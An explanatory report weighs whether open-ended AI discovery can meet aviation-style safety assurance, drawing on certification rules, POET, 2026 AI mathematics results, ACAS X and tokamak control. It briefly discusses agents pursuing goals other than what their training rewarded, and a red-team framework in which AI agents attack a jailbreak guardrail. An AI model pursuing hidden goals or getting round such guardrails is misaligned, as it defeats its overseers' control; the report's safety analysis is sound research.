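# Can open-ended AI discovery meet the safety assurance that high-stakes uses require?

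## What are open-ended discovery and safety assurance?

An open-ended AI system keeps producing things that its observers could not have predicted but can learn from once they see them. The idea comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers try to reproduce the endless inventiveness of biological evolution in software. Safety assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can inspect, that a system meets its safety requirements. It is used in aviation, medicine, defence and other fields where a faulty machine can kill. Both ideas apply when someone wants to use an open-ended system, or something it has made, in one of those fields.

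*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, illustrates open-endedness with a program that designs aircraft. If the program produces a new design every week, and engineers who have studied the first fifty still could not have guessed the hundredth, that unpredictability counts as success by the standards of open-endedness.

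Suppose someone wants to fly the hundredth design. Under US rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its federal regulations, an applicant for a type certificate (the approval of an aircraft's design) must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement and tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how it showed this. The FAA examines the design, test reports and computations, and must find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. A novel design can still qualify, because where the existing rules have no adequate standard for a "novel or unusual design feature", the FAA writes special conditions that secure an equivalent level of safety. But the certificate covers one design, and anyone who changes it so much that the FAA would have to repeat substantially the whole investigation needs a new one. The program is useful because it keeps producing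 different designs, whereas a certificate provides assurance only for a design that stays substantially the same.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness formally. A system S produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which can be any kind of product, such as a design, a proof, a molecule, a program or a behaviour. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer O has a statistical model that predicts later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly that model predicts artifact T. E[ ] denotes the average over the randomness in the system's output.

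The system shows novelty if

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: if the observer stops studying at any point, there is always an artifact further on that is harder to predict than the one in hand. The system is learnable if

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The observer predicts any given artifact better after seeing more of the earlier artifacts. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold.

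As a toy example, suppose the loss is T − t, where t is the last artifact studied and T is the one to predict. An engineer who stops after the tenth aircraft design has a loss of 10 on the twentieth and 20 on the thirtieth, so the designs are novel. If the engineer studies five more, the loss on the twentieth falls to 5, so the designs are also learnable. An engineer who never stops studying always has a loss of 1 on the next design. Open-endedness in this sense therefore does not require new artifacts to become more and more surprising to someone who keeps up.

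Hughes and colleagues use two versions of a noisy television to show that neither novelty nor learnability alone makes a system open-ended. A television showing uniform random static is learnable for a while, because the observer gradually works out the odds of each pattern. Once the observer's model matches those odds, only chance variation remains, which averaging removes, so novelty stops. If someone switches the television from time to time to an arbitrary new distribution, each switch may bring novelty, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so studying them doesn't help the observer predict it.

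Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse might find the aircraft designs novel but could not understand the principles behind them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them but find nothing new. Of the three, only a student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both novel and learnable. The observer also chooses the loss, which determines which features of an artifact count, but must do so before knowing anything about the system. This choice matters for safety because an observer who scores predictions of range and fuel burn may find the designs perfectly learnable and still not know how they would fail.

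A system can also meet the definition without having explored its whole field. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Go, where other researchers found strategies that amateurs can learn and that beat reimplementations of the superhuman program AlphaZero.

Hughes and colleagues call a system infinitely open-ended if both conditions hold however long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended if they hold only up to some time horizon. Their example of the finite kind is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because of limits in the task space and in the size of the agent's neural network. The limit can also come from the observer. An average Go player eventually can't learn any more from a superhuman program's moves. The program is then no longer open-ended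 for that player, though it may be for an expert.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to Hughes and colleagues' definition because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose a measure called the bit-equivalent: the least information about an environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose actions that earn a given expected reward. For them, an environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the running average of this quantity growing in proportion to time. Choosing from a fixed list of n actions is not open-ended, because picking one out never takes more than log n units of information, however long the agent plays. An environment with infinitely many features to combine, most harmful and some good, is open-ended because there is always another good one to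 find. A program whose aircraft kept getting stranger without getting better could meet Hughes and colleagues' definition but not Zhu and Van Roy's.

The 2024 definition still suits this report because critics of open-ended AI also use it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that no single definition captures the whole subject, but they adopt this one with slightly different symbols.

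### What assurance consists of

Engineers start from hazards, conditions that can lead to harm, such as a fuel line that runs close to a hot engine part. They judge the risk of each hazard by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. They derive safety requirements from the hazards, stating what the system must do or must never do. Evidence is whatever shows that the system meets these requirements. NASA's systems engineering guidance lists four ways to obtain evidence: analysis with mathematical models, demonstration, inspection and test. For example, an inspector can look at a safety pin to check that it carries a required red flag, and a pilot can sit in a mock-up of the cockpit to show that every control is within reach.

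NASA distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether a product meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether it does what the customer intended where the customer means to use it. An autopilot that holds its altitude exactly as specified can pass verification, but if the specification left out severe turbulence, validation should reveal the mistake. For a design that nobody foresaw, validation is harder than verification because the people who wrote the standard requirements had other machines in mind. The FAA issues special conditions to cover what those requirements miss.

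The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". At a minimum, the case must show that the system meets its safety requirements, or that something adequately makes up for any it misses, and that the requirements are valid because they come from thorough analysis of the system as designed and built. It must show that the identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, but it does not have to show that nothing can go wrong.

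Certification is the formal step in which an authority or appointed body accepts the evidence. NASA describes it as an audit that the builders go through once, however many copies they make. Verification also happens once, "as long as the design doesn't change". Most machines meet that condition easily, but it is the main difficulty for a system that changes itself in use.

For AI, defining the "given environment" has become a technical task of its own. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, 2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the range of conditions in which it is approved to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists defining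 that domain, and a narrower one for the learned component, among the central parts of EASA's method for certifying machine learning.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives an example of such a boundary in software that calculates how much distance air traffic controllers should leave between landing aircraft. The developers trained models to predict how long each aircraft takes to fly the approach, but they had too little data to prove the models safe for every combination of wind, runway, aircraft type and airline. So the software uses the models only for combinations where the error rate on separate data is below the target and the upper end of its confidence interval exceeds the target by no more than a small tolerance. For all other combinations, it uses a conservative calculation without machine learning. The developers could therefore use the models without understanding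 everything they might do, as long as they knew where the models were reliable.

### What makes a use high-stakes, and what autonomy adds

A use is high-stakes when a failure can kill or injure people, or do damage on a similar scale. EASA matches the assurance effort to this risk and to how much people rely on the AI, so the same tool can need a lot of evidence in one job and little in another. The tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an engineer relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that fits the risk.

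The more autonomous an AI system is, the less chance a person has to catch its errors. EASA sorts aviation AI into four levels. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information with no link to decisions, level 1 systems assist a human, and level 2 systems decide or act under human oversight. Level 3 systems run with limited or no human intervention in real time. In June 2026 EASA put out for comment its first technical guidance on level 3, covering operations in which the human is remote or absent. The higher a system's level, the more of the safety evidence has to exist before it starts work. EASA warns that, even at level 2, placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, training and the means to override the system.

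### Process, running system and artifact

People often say "open-ended AI" of three quite different things, and what an assessor would have to vouch for differs in each.

An open-ended process is a search or training run that keeps producing new candidates. The best-known example in Hughes and colleagues is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Its candidates were the successive versions of the program during training, which kept finding winning moves that professionals would not have expected and could afterwards learn from. AlphaGo was also a narrow optimizer, a system that pursues a single stated goal in a bounded domain, which shows that a fixed objective does not by itself rule out novelty. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes closed-ended AI, the usual contrast, as AI whose designers fix the task, vocabulary, objective and verifier in advance.

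An open-ended system in operation keeps producing novel artifacts while people depend on it. An example would be a flight controller that invented new manoeuvres with passengers on board. Its artifacts are its own actions, which take effect immediately, so nobody can examine them first.

A single artifact is one product of open-ended discovery, such as a wing, a molecule, or a trained model with fixed parameters. The process that produced it may have been highly unpredictable, but the artifact itself has definite properties and can be tested for a year. A type certificate applies to this sort of object.

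If an artifact is an agent that can itself learn, taking it out of the discovery process does not end the unpredictability. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish between what the designer of a search wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Their main example is evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction but produced humans, who use birth control. Inspecting a process's incentives may therefore reveal little about how an agent it produces will behave. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman consider it an open question whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe.

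### The positions

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential to any artificial superhuman intelligence. If so, any field that wants superhuman help will have to deal with open-ended systems. Sheth and colleagues argue that these systems are unpredictable, which undermines any guarantee of their safety. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026) adds that developers must deal with the dangers before large-scale deployment.

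Three middle positions accept part of each claim. Developers could let a system learn freely, then freeze its parameters and code and submit the result for certification. They could confine an open-ended system to making proposals, and people would act only on those that pass a separate check, such as automated proof checking, a clinical trial or human review. Or regulators could allow surprising behaviour only where people can contain and undo mistakes.

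## Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended. Their argument combines definitions with factual claims about how knowledge grows, and only the factual claims can be tested.

### The argument

Hughes and colleagues define artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that accomplishes a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They observe that individuals and societies have gained their knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, and infer that a superhuman system must be open-ended too.

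A system that did every existing task better than anyone alive, but never produced anything new again, would fit the definition of superhuman intelligence without being open-ended. But people keep learning, so they might eventually overtake it. The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended is therefore more convincing for a system that has to stay ahead of humanity indefinitely than for one that only has to do a known job better than people do it now.

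Hughes and colleagues hold that open-endedness comes from experience: to keep producing things that are new to an observer but still make sense, a system must keep adjusting to what it has already made and to what the observer has come to expect. They accept that a dataset could in principle teach this, since once a superintelligence exists, someone could list everything it consumed in training. But they think nobody could efficiently collect that dataset beforehand, because people seldom keep a neat record of how ideas and inventions develop. They expect the fastest route to superintelligence to imitate the scientific method, with a system that forms hypotheses, tests them against evidence and builds on the results. Their claim about collecting data is empirical, and an efficient way of gathering the right data in advance would refute it.

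The last step is close to a deduction, and it reuses the noisy television example. A model can learn a fixed dataset only if the data have learnable patterns. An observer can learn those patterns too, and will then find nothing new in the model's output. But this observer must be able to model the whole training dataset. No human can do that, so Hughes and colleagues accept that a large model may look open-ended to people. They also accept that prompts weaken the deduction, because a model's output depends on its context as well as its training data. In principle, a model could keep recombining old concepts in an open-ended way if something outside it judged which combinations were valid.

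From this, they predicted in 2024 that scaling up models on passively collected data would soon bring little further improvement and would not be enough to reach superintelligence.

### AlphaGo and AdA

Hughes and colleagues support the argument with systems that already met their definition of open-endedness in a narrow domain. One is AlphaGo, whose play was learnable, since people who studied it won more often against the system. They attribute AlphaGo's success partly to the rules of Go, which keep the search manageable, and partly to the fact that humans invented the game and so find its strategies meaningful. Self-play of this kind can't by itself produce science that needs insight from several fields.

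AlphaGo also shows that a system can be superhuman without being open-ended. If its developers had frozen the last version, it would still have beaten the best players, but there would have been no further versions to learn from.

AdA, the agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, chose its training tasks by how much it could learn from each, so its skills built up in an order a human observer could follow. Its novelty was already levelling off, and Hughes and colleagues infer from this that with ten times the computing power it would almost certainly have stopped counting as open-ended, though a bigger network or a larger set of tasks did let it handle a wider range of environments.

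### The case against fixed objectives

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who research evolutionary computation, give a more general reason for open-ended search. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that a stated objective can mislead a search. Ambitious results often depend on stepping stones, intermediate results that don't resemble the goal and that nobody can identify in advance. A search that keeps only what looks closer to the goal discards them.

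Lehman and Stanley applied this idea in an algorithm called novelty search, which ignores the goal and selects candidates only by how differently they behave from earlier ones. It worked on deceptive mazes, where heading straight for the exit leads into dead ends, and on making simulated two-legged robots walk. A later program, the Innovation Engine, evolved images that an image-recognition network confidently assigned to particular classes. It kept the best image for each class and tested every new variant in all the other classes. Images that scored well in one class had often descended from images in seemingly unrelated classes.

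POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, is a more thorough test of the idea, and Lehman and Stanley were among its designers. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a program that invents obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. It starts with one flat course and one untrained neural network, then repeats three operations:

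1. It makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones, for example by widening gaps, raising stumps or roughening the ground. Only courses whose own walker already scores at least 200 may produce offspring. A new course enters the pool only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which keeps out courses that are hopeless or trivial, and the program gives priority to unusual ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own course with evolution strategies, a method that tries many small random changes to a network's parameters and shifts the parameters towards the changes that scored best.
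3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker whenever another does better.

A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues took five hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one, using the same method. The best score on each course, out of five attempts, was between 13.6 and 39.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these had learned to move forward and then stand still in front of the first serious obstacle.

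Direct training is a weak baseline, so Wang and colleagues also built a curriculum for each target course. It started with flat ground and gradually made the obstacles harder, moving towards the target course, with as many training steps as POET had spent on the sequence of courses leading to that target. Agents trained this way often solved POET's courses in the easiest of three difficulty grades but failed on the two harder grades.

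Much of POET's success came from moving walkers between courses. With these transfers switched off, it solved none of the hardest courses. In each of three runs, POET made roughly 19,000 rounds of transfer attempts, and about half of them replaced a walker with a better one. One walker on flat ground had settled into a crouching shuffle. A copy of it, moved to a course with stumps, learned to stand up and jump. After POET moved that copy back to the flat course, it eventually scored 349, while the original reached 309 with the same amount of computation.

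These results support the stepping-stone idea less broadly than they may seem to. POET has no target, so Wang and colleagues had to pick the test courses from those it had already solved. The comparison shows that two goal-directed methods couldn't reproduce what POET happened to find, but not that POET would have solved a course chosen beforehand. Wang and colleagues say POET can't guarantee that, which would matter to an engineer who needs a particular part.

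POET also kept objectives. Each walker had a precise score to maximise, although the search as a whole had no final goal. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), concedes that the original's potential was hard to judge because the test domain was limited and there was no general measure of open-ended progress. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off, like AdA, once its walkers can cross every terrain that its few obstacle settings can produce.

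### How AI made the 2026 discoveries

By 2026 AI was settling famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. These discoveries test the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended more severely than games and walkers do. If systems that are not open-ended can make them, open-endedness looks less essential.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement known until then, a scaled square grid, gave slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more. According to OpenAI (2026), the model found arrangements with at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

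People had already posed the unit distance problem in full. OpenAI ran a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems, without training it specifically for mathematics or giving it a special procedure for searching through proofs. Alon, Bloom and colleagues report in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help improve the presentation. Timothy Gowers, one contributor, describes the problem as the first famous open problem in his circles that AI had solved without human intervention beyond training the model and giving it the problem. Daniel Litt, another contributor, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a human mathematician picks a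 few questions out of curiosity.

The main ingredients were already in print. Erdős's grid rests on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems that algebraic number theorists had long ago proved to exist. Thomas Bloom explains that people missed this because someone had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist in generalising the old construction, and know the relevant number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, thinks that the experts who assembled to study the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one.

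Gowers suggests judging a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the hints "look for a counterexample" and "generalize the best known construction" would help a lot, and he guesses that the full series is fairly short. The discovery came from patiently recombining existing ideas, which Hughes and colleagues had conceded a foundation model might manage if something outside it could judge validity. In mathematics, others can do that by checking the proof.

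The Unique Games Conjecture is harder to explain that way. It is, roughly, the claim that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard even if a poor approximate answer is acceptable. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof along with hundreds of other results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found that the argument "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those that specialists had been using, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Human experts were still making progress when the proof arrived. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the proof.

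Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many theorems that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. 许 (2026) explains the underlying puzzle with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the named position. The hypothesis said that the time needed to find a setting that satisfies every rule, or to show that none exists, must grow exponentially with the number of switches. The new algorithm beats that growth only on inputs too large for any computer, so it is no faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possible setting on any input with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 switches and rules.

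OpenAI has used different search methods. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a group of agents produced OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. For another proof, the company published the prompt, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it served to make the model put in enough effort. In all these cases, people stated the question before the search began.

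### Do these runs count as open-ended?

A single run that takes one problem, returns one proof and stops is not open-ended, because the definition applies to a sequence of artifacts. It is also close to what *Beyond Fixed Representations* describes as closed-ended AI, since people fixed the task and objective beforehand and the standard for a valid proof already existed. Only the vocabulary was open, as the strange new code in the Unique Games proof shows. POET, although simple, was more open-ended in this respect because it made up its own problems.

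However, the novelty condition looks plausible, at least from May to October, if the artifacts are OpenAI's results as they came out over the year. Aaronson records in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model solved ten more significant open problems after the May result. Navier–Stokes followed in September and 372 results in October. A mathematician who had stopped following in May could hardly have predicted the October proofs.

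Learnability is more doubtful. Alon and colleagues quickly understood the unit distance proof and simplified it, and Bloom gives "a moderated yes" when he asks whether it taught mathematicians something new about discrete geometry. The October proofs were harder to understand. Aaronson wrote the day after their release that humans apparently understood almost none of them yet, and Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without help from another AI model. Impagliazzo called the first version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis proof completely unreadable, according to 许, and a team that included him and Paturi rewrote it before publication. Understanding each proof would also not be enough, because the definition requires that studying earlier proofs make later ones easier to predict. A proof about points in a plane may reveal little about how a model will attack Unique Games.

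The sequence also didn't come from one fixed system. OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes model as a next-generation model well ahead of its GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) attributes the October manuscripts to an unreleased internal model. If anything here was open-ended, it was the company's research programme, including the staff who kept supplying better models and more problems. Hughes and colleagues would accept this, since their informal example of an open-ended system is a research laboratory whose papers keep surprising and teaching a student elsewhere.

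The discoveries came from models working on well-posed questions, so they don't require the kind of open-endedness that worries safety assessors most, a deployed system that keeps changing itself. Anyone who expected AI progress in general to level off was wrong, and Gowers, who bet in May that AI mathematics was not about to reach a plateau, was right. But the discoveries can't settle the 2024 forecast, which concerned scaling on passive data alone. Developers usually also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so that the models learn from the results of their own attempts. Hughes and colleagues had listed reinforcement learning as one of four paths towards open-endedness, so supporters can count the 2026 results as evidence that experience matters, although a model can learn from experience in training without being open-ended in use.

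### Is the claim true by construction?

A definition of open-endedness that depends on the observer raises a further worry. If superhuman means beyond what any human can do, humans will find a superhuman system's work hard to predict, so the novelty condition seems to be met automatically. And if anyone may serve as the observer, a supporter can choose one who makes the claim true.

Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once researchers choose a specific observer. Researchers can then measure open-endedness, for example by testing how well people predict a system's next artifacts, by using language models as judges, or by training a prediction algorithm on the sequence of artifacts. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers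 every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. They leave this question open, and the idea offers little practical help because nobody can compute Solomonoff induction exactly.

The reply deals with subjectivity better than with the choice of observer. When Hughes and colleagues conclude that foundation models are not open-ended, their observer can model an entire training dataset, but when they discuss superintelligence, they give priority to human observers. The contrast between the two kinds of system therefore comes partly from the change of observer. A large enough foundation model might seem open-ended to humans for a long time, and a superintelligence might not seem open-ended to the more powerful observer.

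The claim that every superhuman intelligence must be open-ended to humans is not true by definition, however, because open-endedness also requires learnability. A superintelligence could exceed human understanding altogether, as a superhuman Go program exceeds an average player's. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such a system "would no longer be open-ended for human observers". It would still be superhuman, so it is a possible counterexample to the claim taken literally. Hughes and colleagues treat understanding as something that builders must secure, because people can't guide or use a system whose products they don't follow. This makes open-endedness partly a requirement for a superintelligence worth having, and safety assessors could share that requirement.

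Zhu and Van Roy (2026) define open-endedness by how much an agent must know about its environment to keep earning more reward, without reference to an observer. Under this definition, whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended depends on the task. Go has a perfect strategy, and an agent that found it would have nothing left to learn about winning. In mathematics, each solved problem tends to raise others, so a system that stopped learning would eventually fall behind one that kept learning.

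## Do high-stakes jobs need open-ended systems, or will narrow ones do?

A flight controller doesn't need to be open-ended, even if a superintelligence that stays ahead of humanity does. It operates in a limited range of conditions, and engineers can write down its objective and test it against a specification. A narrow optimizer suits this kind of job and can do it far better than a person, without producing anything new after training.

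Sheth and colleagues also argue that an agent trained by reinforcement learning is easier to predict than a search without an objective. The agent has learned to collect reward, so anyone who knows the reward function can expect behaviour that scores well. They treat novelty as a secondary concern in autonomous vehicles and real-time industrial systems, which mainly need quick, reliable responses. How much an objective helps an assessor depends on the job, and aircraft collision avoidance is one of the most favourable cases.

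### Collision avoidance computed in advance

Airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to hit them. It follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough vertical distance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews obey. But changing one rule can alter collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, and as traffic grew, TCAS gave too many unnecessary alerts. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), such alerts wear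 down pilots' trust, and some crews respond by switching to a mode that gives no avoidance instructions.

Its intended successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table computed on the ground. In the version that gives vertical instructions, the designers describe an encounter by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible instructions, plus a "clear of conflict" output when no action is needed. The designers also assign probabilities to what happens next, assuming that the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. Their objective includes a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for giving, strengthening or reversing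 an instruction.

The computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision. The value Q of giving instruction a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is the reward, here a penalty or zero, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is the value of the best instruction a′ in each one. The values of states with no time left are known, so the computer works backward from them, one time step at a time, until the table is complete. In flight, the sensors give only a probability b(s) for each possible state, so the aircraft's computer picks the instruction with the highest Σ b(s) · Q(s, a). Extra penalties discourage some choices, such as descending near the ground. The table stays the same from one flight to the next.

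The optimization still produced behaviour that a person writing rules might not have chosen. If the other aircraft is some way off at almost the same altitude, the best action can be to wait until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. In some states the table gives no instruction, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent an imminent collision. Engineers can find such features by plotting slices of the table before any pilot depends on it.

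Researchers tested the table in simulated encounters, using a statistical model built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They counted near misses, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Tuning the table took 15 months. The team then flew 279 scripted encounters, and airline pilots later used the system for nine months of ordinary flying, which revealed problems with its alerts and its tracking of other aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X beat TCAS on both safety and alert rates in simulated encounters, and that RTCA, a US standards organisation for aviation, accepted it in September 2018 as the next standard.

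Even a well-tested system protects people only within its domain. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people, as Skores (2026) reports in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter*. It was the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in nine years. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended. It is designed not to give climb or descend instructions close to the ground, and the jet was about to land. They think the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for helicopters and similar aircraft. In September 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations inadequate. One of these, Ryan (2026) reports in the AVweb article *NTSB*, concerned whether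 to require equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Both remedies are narrow systems that engineers already knew about.

### Learned control of fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. The plasma is unstable, so a controller has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a simulator to command all 19 control coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. The network was scored on how closely the plasma matched a target shape, position and current. They also used the rewards to keep the network away from conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, in effect building an operational domain into the training. The network then ran on the real machine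 without further training and held several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas at once.

In *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used records of past experiments on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to train a network that estimates how likely the plasma is to develop a disruptive instability. They then trained a controller to keep that likelihood low by adjusting the heating and the plasma's shape. In October 2025, Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would develop AI control for SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth is building in Massachusetts.

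Both controllers are narrow and did something hard, but they are weaker evidence about assurance than ACAS X. This is because when an experiment fails, the operators lose a plasma and perhaps have to make some repairs, and nobody had to convince an aviation-style regulator beforehand.

### Proposals to rely on tools and services

Some researchers would organise all advanced AI in a similar way. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, as a map program suggests a route without driving the car. Eric Drexler made a broader proposal, comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that many systems, each doing a bounded task, could together provide everything people want from a general superintelligence, including research that produces better AI. On this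 view, new services can be developed indefinitely, while each service in use stays within its task.

Versions of the idea have prominent supporters today. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers should build powerful tools rather than systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Bengio's system would be restricted in what it does, but it would have broad knowledge, so its answers could still be too varied to test one by one.

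The writer Gwern Branwen objected in 2016 that tools will lose out to agents. A system that acts on its own saves its owner time, and it can learn more by choosing what to try. AI companies have since moved towards agents. The pressure to use agents is weaker in fields such as aviation, where nobody may install a device without approval.

Bounded services that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination, a risk that Hughes and colleagues raise about systems that combine people and AI. For example, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the one from their collision avoidance system, TCAS. Pilots' procedures now give TCAS priority. A collection of AI services would need many such rules about which service takes priority, and the need for some of them might become obvious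 only after an accident.

### Emergencies outside the specification

A narrow system may have no useful response to an event its designers never considered. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 airliner broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. No procedure existed for this, and a controller built only for normal flight would have kept sending commands to those surfaces. The crew improvised by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

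Hughes and colleagues make a similar argument about society. They say open-ended discovery is essential for managing the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies have developed norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. Because nobody can predict new knowledge, they argue, some safety failures may be impossible to foresee and solvable only after they happen. They therefore want safety measures that adapt to each failure and grow stronger from it. They also warn that open-ended systems might interfere with one another until progress stops, leaving people and AI unable to respond to new challenges.

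This is a good argument for having open-ended invention somewhere, but it doesn't show that the invention must happen inside the system that acts. After the Iowa crash, NASA engineers wrote software that steers an aircraft by engine thrust alone, and in 1995 they used it to land an MD-11 airliner. They had turned the crew's improvisation into a narrow system with a stated objective. The crew had lacked the time to do this, with only about 45 minutes to invent a method and use it.

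An outbreak of a new disease usually leaves more time to test what a system proposes. Moderna settled the sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. An open-ended system might have proposed better candidates, but those could also have gone through trials before wider use. Some decisions, such as whether to close schools, can't wait for trials. A system could suggest options for those too, and officials could choose among them and change course later.

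Cyber defence is a harder case because attackers adapt to the defence. *RvB* (2026) describes a framework in which one team of AI agents attacks a system and another improves its defences after each round. One experiment applied it to a guardrail, a filter against attempts to make a language model break its rules. Over the rounds, the share of attacks the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of turns an attacker needed rose from 1.50 to 11.09. The defenders changed the guardrail between rounds, so someone could have tested each new version before using it. But even the final version stopped fewer than half the attacks, and real attackers may attack before testing is finished.

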